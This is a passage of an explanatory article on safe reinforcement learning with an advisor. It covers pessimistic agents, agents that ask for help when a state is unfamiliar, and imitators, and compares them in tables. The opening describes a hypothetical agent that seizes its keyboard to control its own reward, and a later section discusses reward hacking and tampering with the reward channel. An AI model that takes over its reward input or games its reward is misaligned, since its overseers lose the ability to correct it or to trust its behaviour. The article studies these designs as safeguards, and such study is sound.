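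An agent that gives the keys hypothesis a probability of 95% expects 0.955 on average from seizing the keyboard, so it seizes it. A pessimistic agent with the same probabilities and β at 0.99 considers both hypotheses, values the seizure at 0.1, and keeps working. With β at 0.9, it would consider only the keys hypothesis and seize the keyboard.

This argument needs much less pessimism than the theorem does, but it depends on the satisfaction hypothesis remaining plausible. One typing error could refute that hypothesis. A version that allows for errors would survive, but it is longer and therefore less likely from the start. The keys hypothesis is also correct about where the numbers come from. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they call for more rigour in any reassuring argument of this kind.

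In a comment on Cohen's post, Shah wrote that avoiding existential catastrophe, in a sense, only requires AI systems not to do extreme things in new situations, a point he considered underrated. But he doubted that a method that uses no information about human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques. Cohen partly shared this doubt, writing that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could trust. He also wrote that the agent is "definitely not tractable" and suggested approximating it with an adversary that searches for a simple world that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan would go badly.

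### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

An agent can also be cautious without listing possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), the agent asks for help whenever its current state is too far from those in which it has already received relevant advice. This paper considers only catastrophe. Each action has some chance of avoiding it, and the agent should survive nearly as often as its advisor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to total reward.

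Both papers assume what they call local generalisation. If the agent in state s copies an action the advisor took in state s′, instead of doing what the advisor would do in s, the danger increases by at most L times the distance between s and s′, for some constant L. In an example by Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should nearly fit the other.

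Sharp borders make L large. If driving forwards is safe 10 cm from the top of the stairs and certain to end in a fall at 5 cm, L is at least 20 per metre, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. Distance also has to reflect the differences that matter. If the description of the hotel's rooms makes all the radiators look alike, room 23 will be at zero distance from the others, even though only its radiator breaks the robot's sensor. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to its nearest relevant advice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody can yet do.

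The proof begins with an ordinary learner that predicts the advisor's action and hears the right answer at every step, in a setting where mistakes have no lasting effect. Three reductions turn it into an agent for a world with traps:

- **Fewer answers:** The agent asks at random on about k of its T steps and trains the learner only on those. This multiplies the learner's mistakes by roughly T/k.
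- **Catastrophes:** Before taking the action that the learner suggests, the agent looks for the nearest state on record where the advisor took that action. If it is more than ε away, the agent asks and does what the advisor would do. A mistake in a familiar state therefore adds at most Lε to the danger.
- **Reward:** The algorithm stays the same. If it avoids catastrophe for every possible definition of catastrophe that meets the assumptions, it also visits states about as often as the advisor would. Its total regret is then at most about T times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

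Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. Both the total regret and the number of questions then grow sublinearly, roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

With one dimension and a million steps, ε is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32 mistakes, which together add about 0.03 to the danger. With ten dimensions, ε has to be about 0.28, because covering the space more finely would take too many questions. The agent makes only about two mistakes, but each can be serious. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

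| Dimensions, n | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until average regret falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |

The share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at the same slow rate. The number of values needed to describe a situation, n, is two for a robot's position on a floor but thousands for a camera image. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" for large n, and expect that starting with a set of recorded advice would improve it considerably.

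The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the advisor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn. It must meet one of two standard conditions from learning theory. The first is that the class is simple by the Littlestone dimension, a demanding measure. The second is that it is simple by the VC dimension, a looser measure, and that the next state is random enough that no small set of states is too likely. Plaut and colleagues summarise their catastrophe result as showing that if an agent can learn a class of policies when there is no risk of catastrophe, it can also learn that class when there is, given an advisor and local generalisation.

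### Matching the advisor without seeing a reward

This agent observes the state of the world at every step and the advisor's action when it asks, but it never observes a reward. Plaut and colleagues removed rewards from the setting because their algorithm does not use them. The reward function appears only in the proof, to score the agent afterwards.

The agent therefore behaves the same way whatever the reward function is, and the guarantee holds for every reward function, including the intended one, which nobody has to write down. If the owner cleans the house and never tips out the bin, the robot will in the long run produce nearly as much real cleanliness as the owner, whatever reward a dust sensor would have produced.

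This removes a large part of the reward-hacking problem. Neither this agent nor the imitator by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda has a specified reward to game, a reward channel to tamper with, or a motive to make its owner easier to please. Errors in the advice remain a problem, because both agents treat whatever the advisor does as correct. For example, if an owner tips out the bin every Friday, the robot will do the same.

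The regret bound gives some protection against states that would mislead the advisor. The proof limits how far the agent's probability of being in any set of states, including these corrupt ones, can differ from the advisor's. The limit applies to the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so if the advisor would never enter a corrupt state and the allowed difference is 0.03, the agent could still be in one 3% of the time.

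The designers give up improvement on the advisor. Kosoy's robot can learn to take the short way to the bedroom from an owner who uses it only occasionally, because it observes that the short way brings more reward. A robot that observes no reward has no reason to prefer the short way, so if its owner always takes the long way, the robot will too, however many steps it has. This may be acceptable for a cleaning robot that saves its owner an hour a day, but it would be a serious limitation for an AI system meant to prevent a catastrophe that its advisor could not.

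### Four designs compared

The table compares these agents with DRL. The last row covers both versions of DRL, the one in the 2019 theorem and the one in the earlier result on corrupt states.

| | DRL | Pessimistic agent | Imitator that asks | Agent that asks in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | Best possible policy | Advisor's score, in the limit | Advisor's behaviour | Advisor's total reward |
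| What the agent observes | States, rewards, advisor's actions when it delegates | Observations, rewards, advisor's actions when it delegates | Observations, advisor's actions when it asks | States, advisor's actions when it asks |
| Can it surpass the advisor? | Yes, with a general proof | Yes, but with a proof only for a toy case | No | No guarantee |
| State space | Finite | Unrestricted; depends on the whole history | Unrestricted; depends on the whole history | Infinite, with a measure of distance |
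| Computability | Manageable for a short list of hypotheses | Intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple | Computable if the models are, but costly for long lists | Computable, but costly in its present form |
| Protection against a corrupt reward | None in the 2019 theorem; the earlier version avoids corrupt states if the advisor does | Probably avoids simple hacks that have no precedent, if β is high enough | Sees no reward, but copies the advisor's errors | Sees no reward, but copies the advisor's errors |

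DRL can have the strongest guarantee because it makes the strongest assumptions about its advisor, who must never make an unsafe move and must sometimes make the best one. The proofs for the other agents allow the advisor to be mediocre or even reckless, as long as the agent's models or policies include that behaviour. But an agent that does as well as a reckless advisor may still be unsafe. If the owner regularly sends the robot down the stairs, for example, the agent may do so too.
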